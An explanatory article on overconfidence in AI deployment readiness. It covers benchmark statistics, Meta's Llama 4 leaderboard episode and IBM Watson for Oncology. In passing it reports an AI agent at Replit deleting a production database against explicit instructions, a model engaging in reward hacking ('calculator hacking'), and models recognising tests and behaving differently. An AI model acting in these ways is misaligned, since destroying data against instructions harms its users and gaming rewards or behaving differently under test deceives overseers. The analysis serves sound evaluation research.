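# Overconfidence in deployment readiness: when AI developers take resources or test scores as proof that a system is ready

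## Readiness judgements and what test results can support

Overconfidence in deployment readiness occurs when an AI developer is more confident that its system is fit for use than the evidence warrants. A readiness judgement is the decision, after testing, that a system such as a chatbot, coding tool or medical assistant can go to users, or into use inside the company, at an acceptable risk of failure. Misplaced confidence often comes from a resource advantage, which means having more computing power, money, data or staff than competitors. It can also come from a benchmark advantage, which means having a higher score or rank than competitors on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems.

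A capability claim is about what a system can do. A readiness judgement also depends on the particular use, the failures that matter in that use, and the failure rate that somebody is willing to accept. Even the best available model may therefore not be ready.

AI agents' accuracy rose clearly over 24 months of model releases, but their reliability rose only a little, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested 15 models as agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a code terminal. They scored accuracy separately from reliability, for which they used twelve measures, including consistency across repeated runs. An agent that always solves the same half of the tasks has the same accuracy as one that solves every task on half of its attempts, but the first gets the top score for consistency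 and the second gets zero. The researchers also point to incidents such as one in which the software company Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database against explicit instructions. By their account, internal assessments had rated the agents in these incidents as capable.

### From a score to a release

A benchmark score supports release only through a series of inferences. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) draws on the measurement theorist Michael Kane, who treated validity as a property of the conclusions people draw from a score, not of the test itself. A score may support a modest conclusion without supporting a sweeping one, and "this system is ready" is fairly sweeping. It requires four things, any of which can fail while the others hold: the test measures the intended ability, the tested version is the released one, real use resembles the test, and rare failures would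 have shown up in testing.

A test can fail to measure the ability it is meant to measure. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) reports that a model can solve some medical question sets with images, such as one from the journal *JAMA*, using only the text. A high score on such a set is weak evidence that the model can read a scan. Skill at one task also doesn't guarantee skill at a similar one, because models' abilities are uneven, which Nguyen (2026) discusses as "jagged intelligence" in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*.

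The tested version can differ from the released one even when the model is the same, because a product also includes tools, instructions and filters. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, had the newer GPT-5.4 write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour. One fault was what they call calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking (behaviour that earns credit in training without doing what the user wants). Without looking at the outcome, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate in actual use was 35.2. They attributed most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments. Developers can also bias test results upward by measuring many variants and reporting only the best (a selection effect).

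The clearest numbers on what happens when real use differs from the test come from a randomised trial by Bean and colleagues, reanalysed in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026). Language models named the right condition 95% of the time when given a complete, doctor-written description of a case. Accuracy fell to 83% with patients' own wording and to 64% when the exchange ran over several turns. When real people used the models and made the final choice themselves, they got the condition right 34% of the time. People without a language model did as well. Raman and colleagues warn that the share of the loss assigned to each step depends partly on the order in which the assumptions are relaxed, and that the numbers may not carry over to other settings. Still, about half of the loss came from what people did with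 the advice after the conversation, which no question set can measure.

A test can easily miss rare failures by chance. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that gives a harmful answer to one such prompt in a thousand has a 59% chance of responding to all 520 without giving one.

### Three forms of overconfidence

Psychologists use "overconfidence" for three different errors, which Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, separated.

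Overestimation means thinking you performed better than you did. For example, a student overestimates her score if she believes she got five out of ten quiz questions right when she got three. A developer would make this error if it took the 95% in the diagnosis trial as the success rate patients would get.

Overplacement is having too high an opinion of one's rank, as when a student thinks her score was the best in the class but half the class did better. A frontier developer (one that trains models among the most capable) would be overplacing itself if it assumed that its capable agents were also much more reliable than its rivals' agents. Rabanser and colleagues found little difference in reliability among the leading providers.

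Overprecision is being too certain that one's estimate is accurate. When researchers ask people for a range that they are 90% sure contains some quantity, such as the length of the Nile, the range contains the true value less than half the time. The calculator-hacking forecast shows how overprecision could mislead people about AI. Predictions by the same method were generally within a factor of two to five of the true rate. Someone who applied even the factor of five to the forecast of 1.7 cases per 100,000 would have expected at most 8.5, but the true figure was four times that. Williams and colleagues did not claim such precision, and they say that errors of this size limit how far one can rely on the method.

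These errors can move in opposite directions. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate how well they did but believe that others did better. On easy tasks, they tend to underestimate their score but believe that they beat the others. Moore and Healy's explanation is that people have imperfect information about their own performance and worse information about everyone else's, so both guesses end up closer to what they expected beforehand, especially the guess about others. Suppose that everyone in a class expects to score 5 on a quiz, but it turns out to be easy and everyone scores 8. A typical student might guess 7 for herself and 6 for the rest. Imperfect information is enough to make her both underestimate her own score and overplace herself relative to the class.

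It is unclear how well this applies to companies, since the theory concerns individuals taking quizzes, and AI developers can look up their competitors' published scores. The mechanism seems more plausible for unpublished information, such as how often a rival's product fails in ordinary use. The distinction between rank and performance matters either way, because a developer can judge its rank correctly and still misjudge its performance.

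### Why a lead does not settle the matter

A lead in resources or benchmark scores is evidence of how a system ranks against its rivals, but readiness depends on meeting an absolute standard. Suppose a company will accept one harmful answer in 100,000. Its model gives one in 2,000, and the best rival's gives one in 1,000. The company's rate is half its rival's but still fifty times what it will accept. If the rival's model got worse, the company's lead would grow, but its users would face the same risk as before. A resource advantage is even weaker evidence of readiness, because computing power and staff make a good system more likely, but someone still has to measure the system.

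Comparing a system with another can settle whether it is ready only if the other system is already acceptable for the same use and the comparison covers the failures that matter. For example, developers have good reason to consider a new version ready if it fails less often than an accepted older version in the same product. Beating a competitor doesn't support that judgement if nobody has shown that the competitor is acceptable.

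Models with similar test scores can also fail at different rates. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, a 2026 paper on repeated sampling, calculates expected failures by multiplying the number of queries by the failure rate per query. By this calculation, models with similar scores by category can differ tenfold in expected failures at scale. The result also depends on what counts as a failure. In the paper's tests, GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.10% of outputs, while Gemma produced almost none but failed to refuse in 14.14%. Which model is closer to ready depends on whether the intended use can better tolerate gibberish or compliance with requests the model should refuse.

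### What a clean record allows: the rule of three

Developers often have test records with no serious failures. Such a record does not show that the failure rate is zero, though it is easy to read it that way. Statistical methods can set a definite limit on what the record supports.

Let p be the probability that the system fails on any one use, and suppose that the uses are independent. The chance that one run goes well is 1 − p, so the chance that n runs all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The question is how large p could be before a clean record became surprising. By the usual convention a result is surprising if it had less than a 5% chance of happening, so the upper bound on p is the value that solves

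(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, no failures in n independent trials gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero deaths or even zero complications for the new keyhole operations. Eypasch and colleagues give the rule for n above 30.

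If an AI system has 3,000 clean test runs, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If people use the system ten million times a day, that clean record is compatible with 10,000 failures a day. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the developer would need 30 million clean runs.

The figure of 10,000 failures a day is an upper bound, not a forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns against using a 95% bound as an estimate in later calculations, and notes that supposedly neutral starting assumptions can give conflicting results. In this example, treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before testing gives an expected rate of 1/3,002 after 3,000 clean runs, or about 3,300 failures a day. The Jeffreys prior, another standard starting assumption, gives half that. The paper recommends using whatever is already known,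 which for an AI system might include its predecessor's record.

These calculations assume that outputs fail independently of one another. The repeated-sampling study drew 9,000 outputs per model, 100 from each of 90 prompts. If a model had produced no failures, 3/n with n = 9,000 would put the upper bound on its failure rate at 0.03%. But if failure depends mostly on the prompt, the test has covered closer to 90 independent cases, and the bound is closer to 3/90, or 3.3%.

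The trials must also be representative of real use, and ordinary safety tests do badly on this. Williams and colleagues note that developers choose test prompts to be difficult or adversarial, and that models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently. Such prompts are good for finding weaknesses but poor for estimating how often things will go wrong. Where a type of misbehaviour changed substantially between models, OpenAI's difficult-prompt tests predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, hardly better than chance. Replies to ordinary past conversations predicted it 92% of the time on the same categories.

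The rule of three also assumes that the developer fixed the number of trials in advance and saw no failures. In practice, test teams find faults, repair them, look at results as they come in and stop when they feel satisfied. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) address this kind of testing by bounding the chance that the next session will show a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. Their bound stays valid however often the developer checks it and whenever testing stops. The basic version still needs independent inputs from the distribution of real use, though an extension handles test tasks that differ from it in a known way. The bound doesn't cover kinds of failure that testing has already found, which the developer still has to fix or plan for.

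Clean results are still useful evidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result should shift belief between a worrying harm rate and a rate half as high. If the worrying rate is 1%, 138 clean prompts halve the odds that it is the true one, and 458 cut them to a tenth. If it is 0.1%, all 520 prompts of AdvBench cut the odds by less than a quarter. Even 100,000 clean trials cannot halve the odds once the worrying rate falls below about 1.4 in 100,000. A clean result on a benchmark of modest size is therefore good evidence about frequent harms, but for rare catastrophic ones Kaur recommends that developers look for another kind of evidence instead of adding more prompts.

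### Selecting candidates or justifying deployment

The most direct arguments about what benchmarks can support come from medicine. In *Position: Benchmarks Cannot Establish Deployment Readiness of Clinical AI*, a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Zhang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should use benchmarks to identify candidate models and never to justify deployment. They observe that many models at the top of benchmarks have done poorly on seemingly related clinical tasks, while others with modest scores have brought clear clinical benefits. To establish readiness, they want prospective studies, which follow a system's use in care as it happens. The abstract on the conference's page makes a milder claim, that benchmarks "often tell us very little" about readiness. Examples of failure support this claim more easily than the stronger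 one, which needs an argument that no benchmark could establish readiness.

Better questions can make a benchmark more like real conversations, but they cannot show what people do afterwards. In one study Raman and colleagues describe, health workers liked the notes a language model helped them write, but the model did not improve their decisions about which patients to test. *CardioBench* (2026), a cardiology benchmark, comes with a statement that it does not support autonomous deployment of any model it covers. Current practice falls well short of the evidence Zhang and colleagues ask for. In *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, Science News reported a review in which only 5% of studies evaluating language models for health care used real patient data.

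There is still a strong case for using benchmarks as a filter, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Benchmarks are much cheaper than a clinical trial, and they test every model on the same tasks. A model that cannot name a condition from a complete description is unlikely to do so from a patient's incomplete account, so a bad score can save the cost and risk of a trial. Benchmarks can also be improved. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, criticise building medical benchmarks from licensing-exam questions, but they think researchers can and should check empirically whether a benchmark reflects the clinical work it is meant to represent. Raman and colleagues propose that a hospital choose among models using the benchmark closest to its own intended use, then test the remaining assumptions in stages.

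However, a filter based on test scores can be too strict. If systems with modest scores sometimes help patients, a hospital that considers only the highest scorers will reject some useful systems. The evidence better supports setting a low minimum score to exclude hopeless candidates than choosing the system that ranks first.

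## Meta's Llama 4: the largest cluster and a leaderboard place

Meta released its Llama 4 language models in April 2025. It had trained them on one of the world's largest computing clusters, and it announced that one of them ranked second on a popular leaderboard. But the version that ranked second was different from the one the public could download.

### From the cluster to the release

In October 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors that Llama 4 was training on a cluster "bigger than 100,000 H100 AI GPUs" (Nvidia processors made for AI work), and bigger than anything he had seen reported elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *Meta is using more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 AI GPUs* notes that Elon Musk's company xAI had switched on a cluster of similar size in July, so Meta's lead may have been small. Zuckerberg also said that Llama 4 would have stronger reasoning and be much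 faster, but he gave no details of what it could do. He did not claim that the size of the cluster made the model ready.

After reported delays, Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on a Saturday in April 2025. Meta said Maverick had scored 1417 on LMArena (or Chatbot Arena), a website where people compare chatbots' answers without knowing which chatbot wrote them. According to Gizmodo's *Meta Cheated on AI Benchmarks*, this put Maverick just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and just above OpenAI's GPT-4o.

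Observers soon found that the score belonged to a different version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which Meta had tuned for conversation. Gizmodo reports that Meta had acknowledged the difference in the announcement's fine print. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* accepts that Meta had labelled the model correctly, but objects that Meta did not tell readers the results did not apply to the downloadable model. When The Verge asked about this, Meta replied that it experimented with all sorts of versions.

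LMArena said that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", in a statement that the software developer Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results, promised to update its policies, and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it came in 32nd.

Meta had also planned a larger flagship model, Behemoth. Nusca (2025), in *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Meta had postponed its release to June and then to "fall or later" because engineers were struggling to improve it substantially. Senior executives blamed the team that had built Llama 4. Meta had never publicly committed to a release date. It planned to spend about $72 billion on capital projects that year, mostly for AI.

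Meta had every resource it had used for Maverick, but it still held Behemoth back when the results disappointed. This is evidence that Meta did not simply take its computing power as proof that its models were ready. Its judgement about Maverick is more doubtful, and assessing it requires knowing what a score of 1417 means.

### How votes become a rating

A user of LMArena types a question, reads the answers of two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Ranking the models by their share of wins would be unfair, because some face stronger opponents than others. LMArena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that assigns every competitor a strength, θ. The probability that model A beats model B is A's share of their combined strength:

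P(A beats B) = θ_A / (θ_A + θ_B)

A computer finds the strengths that make the votes people actually cast most probable. LMArena then puts them on a more convenient scale:

score = 1000 + 400 × log₁₀ θ

On this scale, the gap between two models' scores predicts how often the higher-scoring one should win. A model 400 points ahead should win about 91% of contests, a model 100 points ahead 64%, and a model 20 points ahead just under 53%. Neighbouring models near the top of the table can therefore be almost impossible for a user to tell apart.

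The method also lets LMArena rank two models that have never been compared directly, as long as a chain of comparisons with other models connects them. It assumes that the votes are a fair sample of each model's comparisons.

Even with a fair sample, a score contains some noise, because a model can get lucky with its questions and voters. When a model's opponents are about as strong as it is, the standard deviation of this noise is roughly 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes. That is about 6 points after 3,000 votes and 10 points after 1,200.

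### Why the best of 27 scores too high

Suppose that a developer submits 27 identical copies of a model whose true score is 1400, and that the noise has a standard deviation of 10 points. Any one copy has only a 2.3% chance of scoring above 1420. The chance that at least one of the 27 copies does so is

1 − 0.9772²⁷ ≈ 0.46

The highest of 27 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the best copy will score about 1420. If the developer publishes that score and withdraws the other 26, the public sees a 20-point gain from a model that is no better than before. The selection effect alone produces this gain, even if nobody falsifies a vote.

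Most of the gain comes from the first few copies. With the same noise, the best of two copies gains about 6 points on average, the best of ten gains 15, and the best of fifty gains only 22. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper on private testing at LMArena, uses a simpler formula for the gain from N copies, the standard deviation times √(2 ln N). For 27 copies that gives 26 points, which is somewhat too high because the formula is accurate only when N is very large.

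New votes gradually correct the error, because the copy's score of 1420 came partly from luck in its early contests, and in later ones it should perform like a model with a score of 1400. If LMArena pools all the votes, the 20-point inflation falls to about 10 points once the copy has collected as many new votes as it had when the developer chose it.

Real variants of a model usually differ from one another, which makes the effect harder to interpret. If the true scores of the 27 variants also vary, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the best measured score will be about 45 points above the average variant's. About 36 of those points reflect a real advantage with LMArena's voters, and only 9 come from luck. Testing many different variants is therefore partly a way of finding a better model. The resulting score is a fairly good estimate for the chosen variant, but it misleads people who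 take it to represent the developer's typical model or who use it to compare the developer with a rival who could submit only one model.

### What the study of private testing found

*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that a few large developers tested many unreleased variants on LMArena before choosing which to publish. The researchers worked partly with models from Cohere, a Meta competitor whose models also appear on the leaderboard. They collected 5,864 contests from the website between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had trained them. They attributed 27 private variants on the main leaderboard to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon, and found another 16 Meta variants on the leaderboard for tasks with images.

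These counts are approximate. A model's answer about who made it can be wrong, and the researchers had only one or two answers for a few variants. The collection period also coincided with the run-up to Llama 4, so the counts probably make Meta look more unusual than a full year of data would. On the other hand, the researchers could count only the variants they encountered.

They also could not see the scores of Meta's private variants, so they could not measure how much Meta gained by choosing among them. Instead they experimented with Cohere's models. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling LMArena that the copies were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

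LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the 17-point difference between their scores is ordinary statistical noise. The intervals imply a standard deviation of about 11 points for each score, so two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average. But the researchers' argument depends on this noise, because a developer who sees both scores before choosing can publish the higher one.

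LMArena also disputed the researchers' simulation, which put the gain from testing 20 variants at 100 points. According to LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the researchers drew scores from a normal distribution instead of using the Bradley–Terry model, and the result depended entirely on how wide a distribution they chose. LMArena put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

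A revised version of the paper describes a simulation that generates individual contests and fits the Bradley–Terry model to them. The simulation produces a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants that differ in quality, though a summary in the same version still gives about 100 points for ten. The 50-point figure is better because both the main text and the appendix support it, but it depends on an assumption about how much the variants differ, which only the developers know.

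The two sides disagree less than they appear to when the variants are identical. For 50 copies with 3,000 votes each, the paper's formula gives about 18 points, the exact average for a normal distribution is about 14, and LMArena's figure is 11. Most of the remaining dispute is about variants that differ. LMArena counts the gain from choosing a better variant as a real improvement, and says that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. The researchers count the whole gain as bias. LMArena has the stronger argument if the developer releases the chosen variant.

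LMArena had said that its policy stopped developers from reporting their highest score from testing, because it published a score only for the model a developer released. But the experimental Maverick got its place on the leaderboard, and Meta released a different model under nearly the same name. The policy offers no protection if developers can do this.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall from second place to 32nd. In the experiment with Cohere's larger model, a difference of 38 points covered nine places, and in the worked example, testing 27 identical variants gained only 20 points. This comparison is rough, because scores may be closer together in other parts of the table. Still, the tuning for conversation seems more likely to have caused most of the fall. The main problem with using the score to judge the release was that the tested version was not the released one, and private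 testing may have added to it.

### Training for the leaderboard

Private testing can also give a developer useful data. Users send questions to each variant on LMArena, and a developer that runs the variant on its own servers can keep them. The researchers found that 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" estimates how much training on LMArena data helps, using three copies of a small language model. LMArena data made up 0%, 30% or 70% of their training examples. The test compared each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B, an older Meta model, on a set of 500 questions called ArenaHard. The copy trained without LMArena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the 30% copy won 42.7%, and the 70% copy won 49.9%. The paper's abstract gives the increase from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of 112%.

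The same three models scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. All three had the same amount of training, so replacing other examples with LMArena data made the model much better at the kind of question LMArena's users ask, but no better at exam questions. This is what one would expect if a developer can raise its leaderboard score without improving its model in general, though one other test is weak evidence about general ability.

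LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a different test from the Arena. ArenaHard has a fixed set of questions, and a language model judges the answers instead of human voters. The researchers had justified using it by citing a 98.6% correlation with the human rankings, but that correlation describes models in general and might not hold for one trained on data resembling the test. The experiment shows that LMArena data can be very useful for a closely related test, but the gain with human voters could be smaller. The experiment also provides no evidence that Meta trained Llama 4 on such data.

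### Who could test, and what LMArena changed

The researchers found no private variants from academic laboratories, and suspected that only some developers knew they could submit several variants. LMArena denied favouring anyone. It said it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that larger companies submitted more because they built more. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, and by its count this was two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. The Decoder quotes it as saying it tried to satisfy every testing request it could.

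Equal access would make the leaderboard fairer to developers, but it would not make the scores more accurate. If every developer submitted 27 variants and published only the best, readers could still compare developers, but each published score would overstate how well the model would do in a fresh test.

The paper recommended that LMArena forbid developers from withdrawing scores, limit the number of variants, and disclose how many each developer had tested. LMArena did not adopt the proposal to publish every score. It planned to state that all developers may test several variants. If a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, LMArena would also mark the model's score as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 new votes after release. Those votes would roughly halve the part of the score that comes from luck if the model already had 2,000 votes before release and LMArena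 pooled the old and new votes.

Willison thought that LMArena's first replies missed the most interesting point. He argued that if developers can submit dozens of models and publish only the best score, they have an incentive to game the leaderboard, and the public loses useful information about the models that did badly. The withdrawn scores would help anyone judging readiness. They would distinguish a developer whose 27 variants all scored within a few points of one another from one with a single high score and 26 much lower ones, even though both could publish the same number.

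### What people at Meta believed

Some critics suspected that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the questions in benchmark test sets, which would have let the models memorise the answers. This was a more serious accusation than choosing a flattering variant. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice-president for generative AI, denied it and said that the company would never do that. Heise online points out that developers train large models on so much public text that it often includes benchmark data, even when nobody intended it.

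In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

Both LeCun's account and Al-Dahle's denial could be true. A team could keep every test question out of its training data and still test one version of the model on conversation and another on mathematics, then report the scores as though they came from a single model. Each score would be genuine, but presenting them together would falsely imply that a user could get all of them from the same download.

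LeCun's statement deserves some weight because he was senior at Meta and the experimental Maverick is a public example of what he described. But he had also said he had almost no involvement in the company's language models after the first Llama. He was leaving to start a company with a different approach, and he considers language models a dead end on the way to superintelligence. He is better placed to report what colleagues said and how Zuckerberg reacted than to say who chose which model for which test.

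It is hard to tell whether Meta was sincerely overconfident or was just presenting the model favorably. At least some people there must have known that the tested Maverick was not the released one, since they had tuned it for conversation and named it "experimental". They probably did not mistake its leaderboard score for the released model's. But the public record does not rule out that they overestimated the released model because they believed the two versions were close enough for the difference not to matter.

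Other people at Meta may have believed the numbers. According to LeCun, Zuckerberg "was really upset and basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved". He may have believed the results and felt deceived, or he might equally have known how the team produced them and been angry about the embarrassment. If he was misled, results that the team produced to make the model look good gave him too much confidence in it.

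The most useful evidence would be Meta's internal documents from before the release. A comparison of the experimental and downloadable versions would show whether the team knew how much they differed, and a written forecast of the downloadable version's rank would show what the team expected. Neither is public. When people asked why Meta had released the models on a Saturday, Zuckerberg answered that this was when they were finished, without saying what standard they had to meet. The comparison of the cases covers the general question of whether organisations that exaggerate in public also come to believe their own claims.

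### The money after Llama 4

LeCun said that Zuckerberg sidelined Meta's whole generative AI organisation after the release, and that many people left. In June 2025 Meta hired Alexandr Wang, the 28-year-old chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data, in a $14 billion deal. Wang took charge of TBD Lab, a new group meant to build Meta's most capable models. Meta also offered researchers at rival firms as much as $100 million to join. When LeCun gave his interview, Meta was working on two new models, code-named Mango and Avocado, for the first half of 2026. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which Axios described as its first AI model under Wang.

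Meta's leaders changed the organisation and paid for new people, which suggests they did not think a shortage of computing power was the main problem. LeCun's explanation is that Meta fell behind because its product teams ignored promising ideas from its researchers in favour of safe and proven ones. He led much of the research, so he has an obvious interest in that account. Both explanations are consistent with Meta having enough computing power and using it badly.

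xAI had a cluster of similar size to Meta's, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* records that xAI's Grok-3 reached the top of LMArena in March 2025, a month before the downloadable version of Maverick came in 32nd. This also suggests that companies with clusters of about 100,000 processors can get very different results. However, a comparison of only two companies, on a leaderboard whose weaknesses this case illustrates, cannot show how much computing power contributes in general.

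By the time Meta released Muse Spark, it had changed its leadership, staff and organisation and had kept spending, so nobody can attribute the new model to any one of these or use it to judge whether Meta's resources were worthwhile. The money clearly did give Meta another attempt. A company with less might not have been able to replace a disappointing team within months and start again. A developer's wealth is therefore a good reason to expect it to keep competing, but not evidence of whether its next model is ready.

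## IBM Watson for Oncology: a quiz-show win taken into cancer care

Watson for Oncology was a program that recommended treatments for individual cancer patients. IBM began selling it to hospitals in about 2014, three years after an earlier Watson system had beaten two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* The program predates today's language models and worked differently, so its faults are a poor guide to what current systems can do. IBM had money, a famous test result and a leading cancer hospital as a partner, and sold the program around the world before anyone had measured its effect on patients.

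### What the quiz tested and what cancer care required

In 2011, Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, who were among the most successful *Jeopardy!* players, according to Science-Based Medicine. Each clue on the show calls for a short factual answer that the producers already know. Contestants get no information beyond the clue, and they can stay silent if they are unsure. Winning was good evidence that Watson could find facts quickly from loosely worded clues.

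Two years later, *Artificial Intelligence Comes to Cancer Care*, a web page from Memorial Sloan Kettering (MSK), described Watson as "ready for a new challenge: advising clinicians on the treatment of cancer". MSK, a cancer hospital in New York, had agreed in 2012 to train Watson for IBM.

Cancer care had almost none of the features that make a quiz easy to score. The information was incomplete and messy. Lynda Chin, who led a separate Watson project at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, said that medical records were full of acronyms, shorthand and mistakes, and that teaching a machine to read them was much harder than anyone had thought. The right answers also kept changing. Mark Kris, MSK's lead trainer, recalled that the guidelines for every patient with metastatic lung cancer had changed within a week of a conference presentation, and said that Watson could not be updated that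 fast.

Often there was no agreed answer. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a reprint of a 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT, describes three MSK oncologists deciding what Watson should recommend when bladder cancer persists after six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients. The radiation specialist said they did not have a randomised trial to support every decision. They still had to choose a recommendation. Patients' outcomes don't settle the question either, because if a patient dies after one treatment, nobody learns whether another would have saved her.

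Hospitals were buying these choices by MSK's doctors. Watson displayed recommended treatments in green, alternatives in orange and treatments to avoid in red, and the doctors decided which category each treatment belonged in. The program searched the medical literature only for studies to show beside the recommendation, and it did not learn from whether patients survived.

Andrew Seidman, one of the trainers, defended this openly. He thought MSK's long experience was the next best thing to randomised trials, and that doctors who rarely see a particular cancer should be able to draw on that experience. That is a reasonable aim, but much more modest than what IBM advertised. One of its sales representatives said Watson could identify "even new approaches" to cancer care.

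### The MD Anderson project

MD Anderson's program, the Oncology Expert Advisor, used Watson technology but was separate from the product IBM developed with MSK. It was meant to combine patient records with research so that community oncologists could give the same standard of care as MD Anderson's doctors. The hospital signed its first contract with IBM in June 2012. MD Anderson's *The future of cancer treatment and research* (November 2013) told patients that its doctors would soon use the system. Texas Medical Center's *IBM Watson Joins MD Anderson in Cancer Fight* (August 2014) compared the project to the first moon landing.

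The University of Texas System, which oversees MD Anderson, published an audit of the project in January 2017. Fierce Biotech reports that the hospital had paid outside firms more than $62 million by the end of August 2016. The technology magazine CIO puts IBM's share at almost $40 million and the consultancy PwC's at over $21 million, while *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum* gives $39 million and $23 million. The hospital's own staff costs would be additional.

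The auditors examined six purchases made without competitive bidding, totaling $51.4 million. They found that the hospital had not formally justified two of them as exclusive purchases, and that someone without the proper authority had signed a change order. Chin told Xconomy, in *UT’s Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*, that signing the order had been a genuine mistake, which people quickly noticed and corrected.

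The project had also bypassed the hospital's usual information technology committees. According to the audit, quoted in The Cancer Letter's *Is it research or run-of-the-mill IT?* (2017), Chin explained that donors were funding a research project whose "high-risk and transformative nature" made it unsuitable for ordinary grants. That description fits an early experiment, but it is hard to reconcile with telling patients in 2013 that their doctors would soon be using the result.

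MD Anderson and IBM extended their contract twelve times and changed the project's goal as they did so. The project began with one group of blood disorders, added five types of leukaemia after eight months, and took on lung cancer two years later. The auditors found that the hospital had paid contractors whether or not they completed the work originally agreed. Chin disputed this, saying the contractors had delivered, though not exactly what a contract written 18 months earlier had described. William McRaven, the university system's chancellor, accepted that goals shift in research, but said the records were too incomplete to determine whether the contractors had met the revised milestones. Without that information, the hospital also could not reliably judge how close the system was to being ready.

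As of September 2016, no doctor was using the Oncology Expert Advisor in patient care, and nobody had piloted it outside MD Anderson. IBM ended support for the pilot system on 1 September. The agreement then in force stated that the system "is not ready for human investigational or clinical use" and prohibited using it to treat patients. The internal pilots had relied on the hospital's old medical records software, and nobody had adapted the system to its replacement.

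IBM replied that the audit had assessed purchasing, not the technology. This is correct, and the auditors warned against reading their report as an opinion on what the system could do. But the same statement from IBM cited the audit for the claim that Watson "achieved 90% accuracy in lung cancer decision support". Becker's Hospital Review's *4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold* reports that the figure came from interviews with staff and measured how often the system agreed with experts. MM&M reports that IBM also told Forbes the system could have been deployed. The agreement's wording may have been partly legal caution, but the system was not ready for use at the hospital because it could not read the hospital's current records.

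The audit does not settle whether the technology could have worked. Chin called the project a technical success. She considered a shortage of data the decisive obstacle, since even 10,000 lung cancer patients were too few to show which kinds of patient respond to which treatment. Dinsmore, in *More Trainwreck Thoughts*, objects that the team knew from the start it had data from only one hospital. He also notes that Chin gave the auditors other reasons for the lack of outside pilots, including too little interest from partners.

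### What IBM's own staff reported

The best evidence about the product IBM was selling comes from two internal presentations in June and July 2017. Andrew Norden, an oncologist and deputy health chief of IBM's Watson Health division, gave them shortly before he left the company. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) reports that the division's management shared the slides widely. The slides described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" that IBM's specialists and customers had identified.

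In one example, Watson recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man who had lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. The drug carries a warning that it can cause fatal haemorrhage and that doctors should not give it to patients with serious bleeding. MSK said it believed this recommendation came from system testing and that no real patient had received it. The documents are evidence of a dangerous fault in the software, but they do not mention harm to any patient.

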